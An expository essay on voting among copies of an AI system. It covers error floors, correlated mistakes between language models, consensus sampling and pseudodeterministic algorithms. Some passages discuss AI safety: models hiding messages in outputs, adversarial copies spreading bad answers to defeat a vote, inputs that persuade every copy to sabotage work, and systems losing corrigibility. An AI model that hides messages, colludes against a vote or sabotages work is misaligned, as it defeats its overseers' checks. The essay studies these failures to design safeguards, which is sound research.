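The 99-to-1 proof covers any evidence that would look the same whichever answer is bad. That includes vote counts, as well as the copies' explanations and criticisms of one another if they are equally persuasive for good and bad answers. The proof fails if the owner can get evidence that depends on which answer is bad.

A checker that is right more often than chance provides such evidence, but weak evidence can lower the floor only slightly. If the distribution of all the owner's evidence in each of the 100 situations is within total variation distance d of a common distribution, the same argument gives a floor of at least 1% − d. But independent evidence accumulates, so a slight advantage over chance that the owner can use many times could eventually remove the floor.

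Prior knowledge can also reduce error without anyone inspecting an answer closely. Suppose the owner knows that 50 of the 100 answers are of a type that is ten times as likely to contain the mistake. Each of the other 50 then has a 1 in 550 chance of being the bad one, so picking one of them gives an expected error of 0.18%, compared with 1% for picking at random from all 100.

The owner's knowledge of the pattern of errors can matter even more. At ε = 2%, if she knows that exactly one answer is bad and that it comes up 2% of the time, she can identify it from the counts and avoid it. If she knows only that bad answers total at most 2%, the most common answer might be a good one. She could still avoid common answers because mistakes tend to repeat, but adversarial copies with access to this policy could spread their bad answers out.

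Scattered errors also do less harm than identical ones when there is only one correct answer. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), eight of 20 responses are correct, and a vote is held among nine drawn at random. The correct answer wins 20.5% of the time if the wrong responses all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. The share of correct responses, 40% in both cases, is therefore not enough to predict how often the vote will be right.

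The owner may also know something about how answers relate to one another. If the question is how many beds the hospital will need, 412 and 415 are different answers, but both may be good enough. When the good answers form an unbroken range of numbers and fewer than half the copies are bad, the median of all the answers lies within that range. Civit and colleagues list similar conditions among the requirements that researchers have set for networks with faulty processes. Three hospital plans have no comparable median. A rule could combine parts of several plans into a new one, but without further knowledge the owner couldn't tell whether the new plan was good.

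Labelled examples are another source of outside knowledge, since samples from the copies carry no labels. In the 99-to-1 example, one answer known to be good would be enough, because the owner could return it every time. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result about detecting false outputs. It represents the set of correct statements as an unknown "language". A detector given only correct examples can succeed in the long run only if the true language could be identified from those examples, which is impossible for many collections of languages. If the detector also receives examples labelled as incorrect, it can always succeed in the long run.

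### Refusing to answer

An owner who may refuse to answer can reduce her error to zero by always refusing. If she answers only some of the time, the proof still applies. Suppose her rule in the 99-to-1 example answers with probability s. Then r₁ to r₁₀₀ add up to s, so in some situation the rule returns the bad answer with probability at least s/100. She gives fewer bad answers only because she gives fewer answers, and at least 1% of those she gives in that situation are still bad.

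Requiring copies to agree can increase the error rate. Suppose the owner runs two copies and answers only if they give the same answer. With 99 good answers and ε = 2%, about 4% of the agreed answers are bad, which is twice the error rate of a single copy. At ε = 0.5%, only 0.25% are bad, which is half the single-copy rate.

Refusal is more useful for separating kinds of question. An owner with a reliable limit on ε can answer when some answer is clearly more common than ε and refuse otherwise. She would answer the multiplication but refuse to choose a hospital plan, so she would get no answer to the questions where she most needed help.

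Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make refusal more effective by using several different models and more information about each. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which, and that the user can calculate how likely each model was to produce any given output. One of their examples is an image containing a hidden message that nobody can detect by looking. The model that inserted it was far more likely to produce that exact image than the others were.

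Their method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates the output's probability under all k models and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

An output that only one model is likely to produce has a low chance of acceptance. If the method rejects an output, it draws another, and after R rejections it returns no answer. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

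The chance of a refusal depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the method refuses after R rounds with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million risk, ten rounds keep the risk below 1 in 100,000 but may end in refusal up to 35% of the time. With 30 rounds, the limit on refusals falls to about 4%, but the limit on risk triples.

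This method doesn't remove the error floor in Christiano's example, where all copies have the same answer distribution. All k probabilities are equal, so the method accepts the first output it draws and the error is still ε. The method needs models that differ in whether they are safe but overlap in their good answers.

In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources produced images with a hidden credit card number. Picking a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. The new method produced none in 30 attempts, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It refused 37% of the time with one round and never with four. The conditions favoured the method because the two safe sources used the same model and the unsafe one gave all its probability to a single image.

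Kalai and colleagues name the lack of overlap as a central limitation. The outputs of ordinary language models may overlap very little even when the models are all safe, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. Overlap is more likely for yes/no decisions and chemical formulas. For a hospital plan several pages long, the method would probably return no answer almost every time.

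## Errors that the copies share

A question with only one good answer can have an error floor too. If most copies make the same mistake on it, a vote returns that mistake, and running more copies makes that more certain.

Suppose an owner asks a system yes/no questions of two kinds and can't tell the kinds apart. Each copy is right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the other 40%. On any given question, the copies' errors are independent. A single copy is right on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of questions overall, but a large vote does not approach perfect accuracy, because Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately. A large vote is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones.

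| Votes | Accuracy on the easier 60% | Accuracy on the harder 40% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17.4% | 66.9% |
| 51 | almost 100% | 7.4% | 62.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Overall accuracy peaks at seven votes and then falls towards 60%, the share of easier questions. Beyond about 40 votes, voting is less accurate than running a single copy.

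The peak follows from the proof of Condorcet's theorem, in which two extra voters matter only when a single vote separates the two sides. In small votes such splits are common on both kinds of question, and the gains on the easier questions outweigh the losses on the harder ones. As the vote grows, close results become rare on the easier questions first, because 80% is further from a coin toss than 40% is. After that, extra voters mostly turn right answers to harder questions into wrong ones. Going from K votes to K + 2 raises overall accuracy as long as

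0.6 × 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.2)^M > 0.4 × 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.6)^M, where M = (K + 1)/2

The second factor on each side is the copy's edge or deficit, |2p − 1|. The condition simplifies to 4.5 > 1.5^M, which holds for M = 3 (going from five votes to seven) but fails for M = 4.

### When more calls lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need*, derived a formula for the best number of votes in mixtures like this one, and found the same rise and fall in practice. They ran GPT-3.5 many times on multiple-choice questions and fact-checking tasks. On AVeriTeC, where the model judged 500 claims, the accuracy of the vote rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. On one of the harder claims, a single call gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time.

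Accuracy on AVeriTeC still rose and then fell as votes were added when the model first discarded answers it judged to be wrong. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a newer one will show the same pattern on any test with a suitable mix of questions. The best number of votes is a compromise between the easier and harder questions. In the example above, seven is best for the mixture, but an owner who could recognise the easier questions would run many copies on those and only one on the rest.

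With more than two possible answers, the limit is the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct, as in the experiments by Komiyama and colleagues. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the *modal ceiling* in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They used existing records of 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers.

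The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Most of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers were scattered. On another 43% of the problems, at least one copy found the correct answer, but a different answer won the vote.

Bay and Yearick also used the records to check whether repeated runs of one model are independent. They compared five separate sessions and found that the model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between them. The correlation between runs on the same problem was about 0.0007, compared with about 0.40 when they pooled all the problems. Repeated runs on a given problem were therefore almost exactly independent, but on many problems a wrong answer was more likely than the correct one.

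### The effective number of voters

The correlation between voters' errors can also be expressed as an equivalent number of independent voters. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed several members of one household. People who live together tend to resemble one another, so interviewing five of them gives less information than interviewing five strangers.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two copies on a randomly chosen question, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each copy is right with overall probability s, the share of right answers among n copies has variance

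s(1 − s)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent copies, the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The n correlated copies therefore give an estimate as precise as one from

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent copies. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, even a million copies are worth no more than ten.

In the 60/40 mixture, ρ is the variance of the success rate across questions, 0.0384, divided by 0.64 × 0.36, which is 1/6. Three copies therefore count as 2.25 independent ones, and no number of copies counts as more than 6. These equivalents do not predict how accurate a vote will be. Five independent copies that are each right 64% of the time would reach 74.9% and seven would reach 78.3%, but a very large vote in this mixture reaches 60%, which is worse than the 64% of a single copy.

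The formula is correct, but Bay and Yearick point out that it describes how precisely repeated runs measure average accuracy, not how well a vote chooses an answer. On yes/no questions, the accuracy of a vote among unlimited copies is the share of questions on which a single copy is right more than half the time. The correlation measures how widely success rates vary across questions, but not how many of them are above one half.

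In a second mixture, suppose a copy is right 52% of the time on 8/11 of the questions and 96% of the time on the other 3/11. The average accuracy is again 64% and ρ is again 1/6. A vote of three is right 65.7% of the time, less than the 67.8% in the first mixture, but accuracy approaches 100% as more copies vote because every success rate is above one half. Bay and Yearick's approximation, which assumes that success rates follow a bell curve, would put the limit at about 76% for both mixtures.

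The same distinction matters for very reliable systems. Suppose that a system has an error rate of 1%, and that 0.2 percentage points of it come from questions on which every copy fails in the same way. The other 0.8 points come from independent errors on the remaining questions. A vote of three then fails on

0.2% + about 3 × (0.8%)² = about 0.22%

of questions. If all the errors were independent, it would fail on 0.03%. A vote of five brings the total down only to about 0.2005%, and no larger vote can get below 0.2%. The correlation is about 0.2 here, which gives a limit of about five effective voters. Five truly independent voters with a 1% error rate would fail on only 0.001% of questions, so anyone who relied on the effective number would underestimate the error about 200 times over.

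The owner can't see this from the 1% error rate alone. She would get some warning by running every test question twice, because both copies would fail on about 0.21% of questions, compared with 0.01% if the errors were independent. She would need a large test with known answers to notice the difference, since 0.21% is only about two questions in a thousand.

### Independently written programs

Copies built by different people might share fewer errors. In *N-version programming*, several programmers or teams write separate programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the majority output is used. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method dates from 1978, but because of its cost it interested mostly people working on safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started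 experimenting with many versions again.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests. According to Ganssle, editor of the engineering newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, many versions failed in exactly the same manner on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

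Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the particular program in their experiment. Some supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Voting among separate programs can still be useful despite this result, because it can correct the errors that the programs don't share. But a designer who multiplies the individual failure rates together, as if the failures were independent, will greatly overestimate the vote's reliability.

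A small shared error is also very hard to rule out by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in 100 million runs. A shared error that occurred once in 10 million runs would make joint failures about eleven times as common, but a million tests would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it.

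### Errors that different language models share

Companies train language models separately but on much of the same material, and some models are built directly from others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used existing multiple-choice results for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 questions.

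When two models on the Stanford leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Some pairs almost always chose the same wrong option. A model from Google and one from Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

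Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues had accounted for shared company and architecture. On the Stanford leaderboard, when both models were wrong, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer as a typical model about 5.5 percentage points more often. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore makes a panel's errors more likely to coincide, which makes voting less effective at correcting them, although the strong models make fewer errors.

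The comparison with chance assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to include options that match common mistakes. Two models with nothing in common could therefore choose the same wrong option. The reason they agree makes no difference to a vote, since that option gets two votes either way. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong. It measures how often they chose the same wrong option on those questions, but not how often they fail on the same question, and a vote depends on both.

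Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in one measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent, so agreement alone makes good models look alike. Their measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement expected from accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

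For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree on the correct option 64% of the time and on the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.04/3), for a total of 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 would mean they agreed no more than independent models with the same accuracy. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a confident choice counts differently from a near tie.

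Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The problem also arises when one model checks another. When nine models judged the written answers of 39 others, each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct.

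Some errors affect every available model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, so a vote among any number of them could not have returned the correct answer to those questions. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 gave the same wrong answer. These models are now old, and the answer key may be wrong for some of the 160 questions.

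### Panels where consensus helped

More recent results are more favourable to voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated samples from one model with a panel of four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each panel model answered every problem once without seeing the others' work. In the main test, Qwen produced 12 candidate answers per problem, and the methods differed only in how they chose among them. A vote among the 12 candidates was correct on 36.7% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest, and choosing the candidate with the most support from the panel raised this to 56.7%. On the 674 problems of OlympiadBench, the panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points, which could have been chance.

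Letting the panel answer directly gave a larger gain. The four models reached 70.0% on the 2024 AIME problems with one answer each, while 32 samples from Qwen reached 43.3%. Part of this gap may reflect stronger models on the panel, so Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of those models, which keeps average accuracy equal. The mixed panels were still ahead by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 contest, or about four or five problems out of 30. On the 2025 contest and GPQA, they ranged from 0.8 points behind to 3.6 points ahead. The evidence that variety itself helps a lot therefore comes mainly from one small set of problems.

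These results are consistent with the high correlations that Kim and colleagues found. On average, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different companies. Even models from different companies are therefore far from independent. By the formula above, four of them are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, compared with 1.3 for four samples from the same model. Liu asked whether different models do better than repeated samples, whereas Knight and Leveson asked whether separate programs are independent. A panel of different models can do better than repeated samples even if its members are not independent.

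The form of the answers also affects how often models share an error. Kim and colleagues' results on shared wrong answers come from multiple-choice tests, which have so few options that two wrong models must often pick the same one. AIME problems allow many more wrong answers. The four models in Liu's panel all gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but on only 0.4% of MATH-500 and none of the 60 AIME problems. Liu describes such errors as close to zero in competition mathematics and larger in science, but the rate was higher on OlympiadBench (4.0%) than on GPQA (3.0%), which is a science test.

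Liu examined each of the six GPQA questions that made up that 3.0%. Two of the shared answers were correct but in a form the grading program didn't recognise. In each of the other four cases, the models had all made the same assumption. On one question, all four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. On another, all four linked an absorption line to the best-known line of hydrogen, when the expected answer was the cold gas between the stars. Separate training is unlikely to remove such errors, because the models have learned the same conventions.

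The reliability of a unanimous answer depends on the type of question. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

Liu also gives a formula that predicts a panel's accuracy from its average accuracy, its error correlation and how its wrong answers cluster. The predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points across seven tests. Because mixtures with the same accuracy and correlation can have different limits, as the two above do, the formula also assumes that success rates follow one particular smooth curve, the Beta distribution. That curve would put the limit for both mixtures at about 75%, when the true limits are 60% and 100%. On the 2025 AIME problems the formula predicted 53.1% and the panel reached 43.3%, though with only 30 problems, chance could explain much of the difference.

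Adding models also does not guarantee that a panel will beat its best member. Dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its accuracy on the 2024 contest from 70% to about 77%. Liu notes that a vote among models of very unequal strength does not beat the strongest one. Someone without labelled test questions to identify the strongest model may still prefer the vote.

### Inputs that make every copy fail

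Christiano had set shared errors aside as a separate problem, security amplification. He later explained how it differs from reliability amplification by imagining many copies of himself working together. If each copy has an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million, a large group will rarely contain more than one such copy at a time, and the rest can keep it in check. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

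He called such an input an *attack*, and hoped to combine copies with this weakness into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. He thought it more meaningful to measure how hard a bad input is to find than how common it is. A bad input may be extremely rare among random questions, but an adversary can search for it, and a system that searches for whatever its overseer will approve may find it without any adversary.

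Voting can't fix errors that the copies share, because every copy receives the same input. Christiano proposed breaking up the input so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose a system fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". In his scheme, called *meta-execution*, a separate copy would handle each word, and others would work with descriptions such as "the sentence with this list of words". The group could then work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would have to get the group to produce the phrase, which is probably harder than putting it in the input.

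Splitting up the input also has drawbacks. A group will translate a French sentence less well if no member sees the whole sentence. Splitting may not remove some weaknesses at all, such as being persuaded by a bad argument that still looks convincing after the group has examined every step. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

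The division into two problems raises the question of where a failure that doesn't depend on the input would come from. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Christiano this with *corrigibility* in mind, meaning a system's willingness to cooperate with its operators and let them correct it. Shah would expect a system to lose corrigibility in response to some particular input. He asked why reliability amplification would have any probability of failure left to remove if the designers kept inputs so small and simple that this never happened.

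Language models offer a partial answer. Because their outputs are sampled at random, one copy can get a question wrong that most other copies get right. Bay and Yearick's measurements show that these random errors are real and almost perfectly independent. But the chance of an error differed enormously from one problem to the next, and no single ε applied to every input, which supports Shah's doubt. The errors were also mathematical mistakes, which don't show whether a model would ever turn against its operators by pure chance.

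Shah also noted that voting would make failure more likely on any input where it is already likely, as with the harder questions in the 60/40 mixture. Christiano's two steps would therefore have to work together. Security amplification has to make sure that no input causes failure with high probability, but it doesn't have to remove every bad input. If the magic phrase came up by chance in one run out of a hundred, instead of in every run, the other copies could again outvote the one that read it.

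## Getting correct copies to give the same answer

Voting works when correct copies agree, so one way to avoid the error floor is to make them agree. Sometimes rounding their answers is enough. Suppose the hospital asks three copies what share of last winter's patients were over 70, and each copy estimates it from its own random sample of records. The copies return 0.4471, 0.4468 and 0.4475. If only identical answers are counted together, each gets one vote. Rounded to two decimal places, all three become 0.45, and together they outvote a fourth copy that returns 0.91.

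Rounding works here because the owner knows which answers are close to one another, and any number close to the true share is good enough. Rounding moves a number by at most 0.005, so she loses only a little precision in exchange for agreement. In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, she has no way to know which answers are close to a good one.

Rounding fails to produce a single answer when the true value lies near a rounding boundary. If the true share is 0.4450, about half the copies will return 0.44 and the other half 0.45. A different grid only moves the boundaries. But each of the two good answers still gets nearly 50% of the votes, far more than a bad answer with 1%, so the vote still picks a good answer, though which one may change from one day to the next.

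### Pseudodeterministic algorithms

Computer scientists have a theory of when correct runs can agree on a solution to a *search problem*, which asks for any object with a certain property, such as a prime number of a given length. An ordinary randomised algorithm solves a search problem if it usually returns some valid solution. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, also required that repeated runs on the same input nearly always return the same valid solution. They called algorithms that meet this requirement "Bellagio" algorithms, but the usual name is now *pseudodeterministic*. One use is in cryptography, where several computers may need to generate the same public parameters separately.

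In the standard definition, each input that has a solution must have one canonical solution that the algorithm returns with probability at least 2/3. All other outputs together then have probability at most 1/3, so a vote among repeated runs reduces the error just as it does for yes/no algorithms. Goldreich points out that voting doesn't work for randomised search algorithms in general. Many of them almost never return the same solution twice, so no solution would win the vote.

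Gat and Goldwasser also proved that such an algorithm exists exactly when a fixed procedure can find the solution by asking yes/no questions, each of which a randomised algorithm can answer reliably. If every question has a reliable answer, all runs ask the same questions and reach the same solution. Conversely, if a canonical solution exists, a procedure can find it by asking whether its first binary digit is 1, then whether its second is, and so on.

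Suppose 40% of copies propose that the hospital only move routine surgery, 35% that it only hire temporary nurses, and 25% that it only run a vaccination drive. If the owner takes a separate vote on each measure, a majority opposes each one and the hospital does nothing. She can avoid this by discarding the plans that conflict with each result before asking the next question. If she asks about surgery first, 60% of copies oppose moving it, and 58% of the remaining plans propose hiring nurses, so she chooses nurses. A different order of questions can lead to a different plan.

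This procedure gives a stable result only if no question divides the copies evenly. *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025) studies how much work it can take to settle an even split. In one of its examples, an algorithm has to report whether a string of digits is mostly ones or mostly zeros, and either answer is acceptable if neither digit makes up at least two thirds of the string. Reading one random digit and reporting it gives an acceptable answer at least two thirds of the time. On an evenly divided string, though, the algorithm returns each answer half the time.

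The paper also considers a version in which two people each hold a string of n digits and must decide whether their strings mostly match. If they can pick a random position together, they only need to compare their digits there. If they must also give a consistent answer in every borderline case, they need to exchange an amount of information proportional to n, which is within a constant factor of sending the whole string. Either answer is acceptable in a borderline case, so the extra communication is needed only for consistency.

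### Several canonical answers

A vote can work even when correct copies give more than one answer. In 2019, Goldreich introduced *multi-pseudodeterministic* algorithms, which may return any of up to k canonical solutions to the same input.

To see how reliable such an algorithm has to be, let P be the total probability of its k canonical answers. The most common of them has a probability of at least P/k, since they can't all be below average. In the worst case, all the remaining probability, 1 − P, belongs to a single bad answer. A good answer is sure to be more common than that bad one if

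P/k > 1 − P, which is the same as P > k/(k + 1)

A large enough vote then returns a good answer almost every time. With one canonical answer, this works as long as the copies miss it less than 50% of the time. The limit is 33.3% with two canonical answers, 9.1% with ten, and about 0.1% with a thousand.

When P is exactly k/(k + 1), a large vote is no longer guaranteed to succeed, because the k canonical answers and one bad answer may each have probability 1/(k + 1). Christiano's example is this case with k = 99. If the canonical answers were not equally likely, the most common one would be more likely than the bad one, and a large vote would still succeed.

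Goldreich's formal definition requires slightly more, a total probability of at least (k + 1)/(k + 2). He chose this figure for convenience. He wanted a value noticeably above the limit of k/(k + 1), because an algorithm only just above it would need an enormous number of repetitions. For k = 99, the definition requires 100/101, or about 99.01%, so Christiano's example falls short by about 0.01 percentage points.

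Meeting the definition would help less than one might expect. If the probability of a good answer is 100/101, split equally among 99 good answers, each has a probability of 1.0001%, compared with 0.9901% for the one bad answer. By a normal approximation, a vote would need about 650,000 copies to cut the error from 1% to 0.1%.

A convention for choosing among answers can reduce k, but it lowers the error only if it leads correct copies to a *good* answer. If every copy in the 99-to-1 example were told to return the lowest-numbered answer, they would all agree on answer 1, but the average error would stay at 1%, as the proof of the floor showed. Telling them to return the lowest-numbered good answer would lower the error, but to follow that rule, the copies would have to know which answers are good.

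### From two answers to one

Goldreich's main example of an algorithm with two canonical answers is the rounded average. An algorithm can estimate the average of a function over an enormous number of inputs by sampling a few of them at random. If it rounds the result, it returns one of two values almost every time, and the number of samples it needs depends only on the desired precision. If the algorithm can learn about the function only by looking up its values, the number of look-ups needed to return a single canonical value grows exponentially with the length of the inputs.

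Estimating several averages at once makes rounding less effective. If ten averages all lie near rounding boundaries, each can round up or down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results. By the rule above, the copies would have to produce one of those sets more than 99.9% of the time.

Goldreich solves this by adding the same small random amount to all ten estimates before rounding them. As this amount grows, the averages cross their boundaries one at a time, in an order that depends only on how close each is to its boundary. Ten crossings allow only 11 sets of results, so the copies need to produce one of those 11 sets just over 91.7% of the time.

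An owner can get the copies to agree even more often by giving them all the same random amount. Goldreich's analysis implies that if the estimates are precise enough, the chance that any of the ten averages is too close to a boundary is at most 1 in 80. When none is, nearly all copies return the same set of results.

Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2021), in *Complete Problems for Multi-Pseudodeterministic Computations*, considered how to reduce two canonical answers to one without such a shared random number. Suppose the two answers are 0.44 and 0.45. If 0.45 is clearly more common, a vote will select it. If they are about equally common, the owner can run the algorithm 16 times and take the smaller value, because both will almost certainly appear. One bad run could produce an even smaller number, but she can repeat the whole procedure and vote on the results.

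Choosing between the two strategies is difficult because the choice depends on how often two runs agree. The owner has to estimate this rate from samples, and her estimate may lie close to the cut-off. She would then vote on some occasions and take the smaller value on others, and end up with two answers again. Dixon and colleagues proved that a canonical estimate of the agreement rate would be enough to convert any algorithm with a fixed number of canonical answers into one with a single canonical answer.

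They proved the same about the *acceptance probability* of a circuit (a fixed yes/no calculation), which is the share of possible inputs that give yes. Random sampling gives a good estimate, and rounding reduces the possible estimates to two, but nobody has found an efficient method that always returns the same one.

Some algorithms are reliable on only some inputs. On those inputs, such an algorithm outputs yes at least two thirds of the time or at most one third of the time, but on others it may be evenly split between yes and no. Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2021) showed in *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism* that a canonical estimate of acceptance probability exists if and only if every problem that such an algorithm solves can be extended to one with a reliable yes or no for every input. One direction is easy to see because, given a canonical estimate, the extended algorithm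 can output yes whenever the estimate is at least 1/2, and this result no longer changes from run to run.

*Complexity theoretic implications of pseudodeterministic algorithms for PPT-search problems* (Goldreich and Tell, 2025) proved that the same condition would give canonical answers to every search problem whose solutions a randomised algorithm can both find and check efficiently. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. Goldreich notes that randomness may not help with such problems at all, in which case deterministic algorithms, which always return the same answer, would solve them.

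### Problems with known canonical answers

Gat and Goldwasser gave efficient pseudodeterministic algorithms for several algebraic problems, including finding a point at which a given non-zero polynomial is not zero. The later paper *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) deals with splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. A network may have many such cuts, and the algorithm has to return the same one each time. The paper also lists matching, connectivity and other network problems that researchers have studied in the same way.

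Finding prime numbers was the most prominent open case. Finding a 1,000-digit binary prime is easy, because about one in 700 numbers of that length is prime and a computer can quickly test each candidate. But two runs that pick candidates at random will almost certainly return different primes. Gat and Goldwasser asked whether an efficient algorithm could return the same prime every time.

*Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that works for infinitely many lengths. For the remaining lengths it may return no prime, though it almost never returns two different ones. No efficient algorithm for all lengths is known yet. Irreducible polynomials play a similar role to primes in algebra, and *Pseudo-Deterministic Construction of Irreducible Polynomials over Finite Fields* (Rai, 2024) gives an algorithm for constructing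 them that works for every degree.

In practice, every copy could use the smallest prime of the required length, found by testing numbers upwards until one passes. Mathematicians believe the gaps between primes are small enough for this to be quick, but they can't prove it. The open question is therefore mainly about proof, and it would hardly stop anyone who needed copies to agree on a prime.

A convention of this kind could also help language models. In the earlier causal example, 40% of copies gave the same invalid set of factors, and the other 60% were split evenly among four valid sets. The owner could ask for the smallest valid set, breaking ties alphabetically. If every correct copy followed this rule, the valid answer would win by 60% to 40%. But each copy would then have to compare all the valid sets instead of finding just one. If more than a third of the correct copies chose the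 wrong valid set, the invalid answer would win again.

### Matching answers that differ in wording

The simplest step for language models is to *normalise* answers before counting them. A program can match equivalent numbers, ignore capitalisation and remove phrases such as "the answer is". If the answers are computer code, it can run them on the same inputs and compare their outputs, so two sorting programs count as the same answer even if they share no lines. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, grouped its candidate programs this way in 2022.

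Normalising can also remove a difference that matters. A program that strips units will treat doses of 12 milligrams and 12 micrograms as the same answer, although the first is a thousand times larger. Similarly, two sorting programs that agree on every test list may differ on an empty list that wasn't tested.

When answers are whole sentences, the owner can *group them by meaning*. A common method is to ask a language model whether two answers imply each other, and to put them in the same group if they do. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this method in 2024 to detect questions on which a model was making things up. If its answers fell into many groups, the model was probably guessing. The owner can also use the groups to take a vote among several copies.

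The vote is then only as reliable as the judgement of which answers mean the same thing. Suppose the hospital asks 100 copies why it ran out of beds last winter. Sixty copies correctly blame staff sickness and 40 blame slow discharges. If the model that compares answers separates "nurses were ill" (35 copies) from "staff were off sick" (25 copies), slow discharges will win. If it puts all 100 answers in one group because they all describe a lack of capacity, the owner has to pick an answer from the group at random and will be wrong 40% of the time, as often as with a single copy.

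Two estimates can also both match a third without matching each other. If estimates match when they differ by no more than three beds, 412 matches 415 and 415 matches 418, but 412 doesn't match 418. The groups therefore depend on which estimate the comparison starts with.

The hospital's plans show how grouping can make matters worse. Suppose 40% of copies give good plans that move surgery, 35% give good plans that hire nurses and 24% give good plans for a vaccination drive. The remaining 1% of copies give bad plans. If the owner groups the plans by their main measure, the surgery group wins, and she returns one of its plans at random. Her error depends on which group the bad plans fall into:

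| Where the bad plans fall | Share of bad plans in the winning group |
|---|---|
| In the nurses or vaccination group | 0% |
| Spread over the groups in proportion to their size | 1% |
| All in the surgery group | 2.4% |

Adversarial copies that can guess which group will win would all join it. A finer comparison could separate their plans from the good ones, but the owner would need to know which details matter. If she separated plans by every detail, each plan would again be in its own group.

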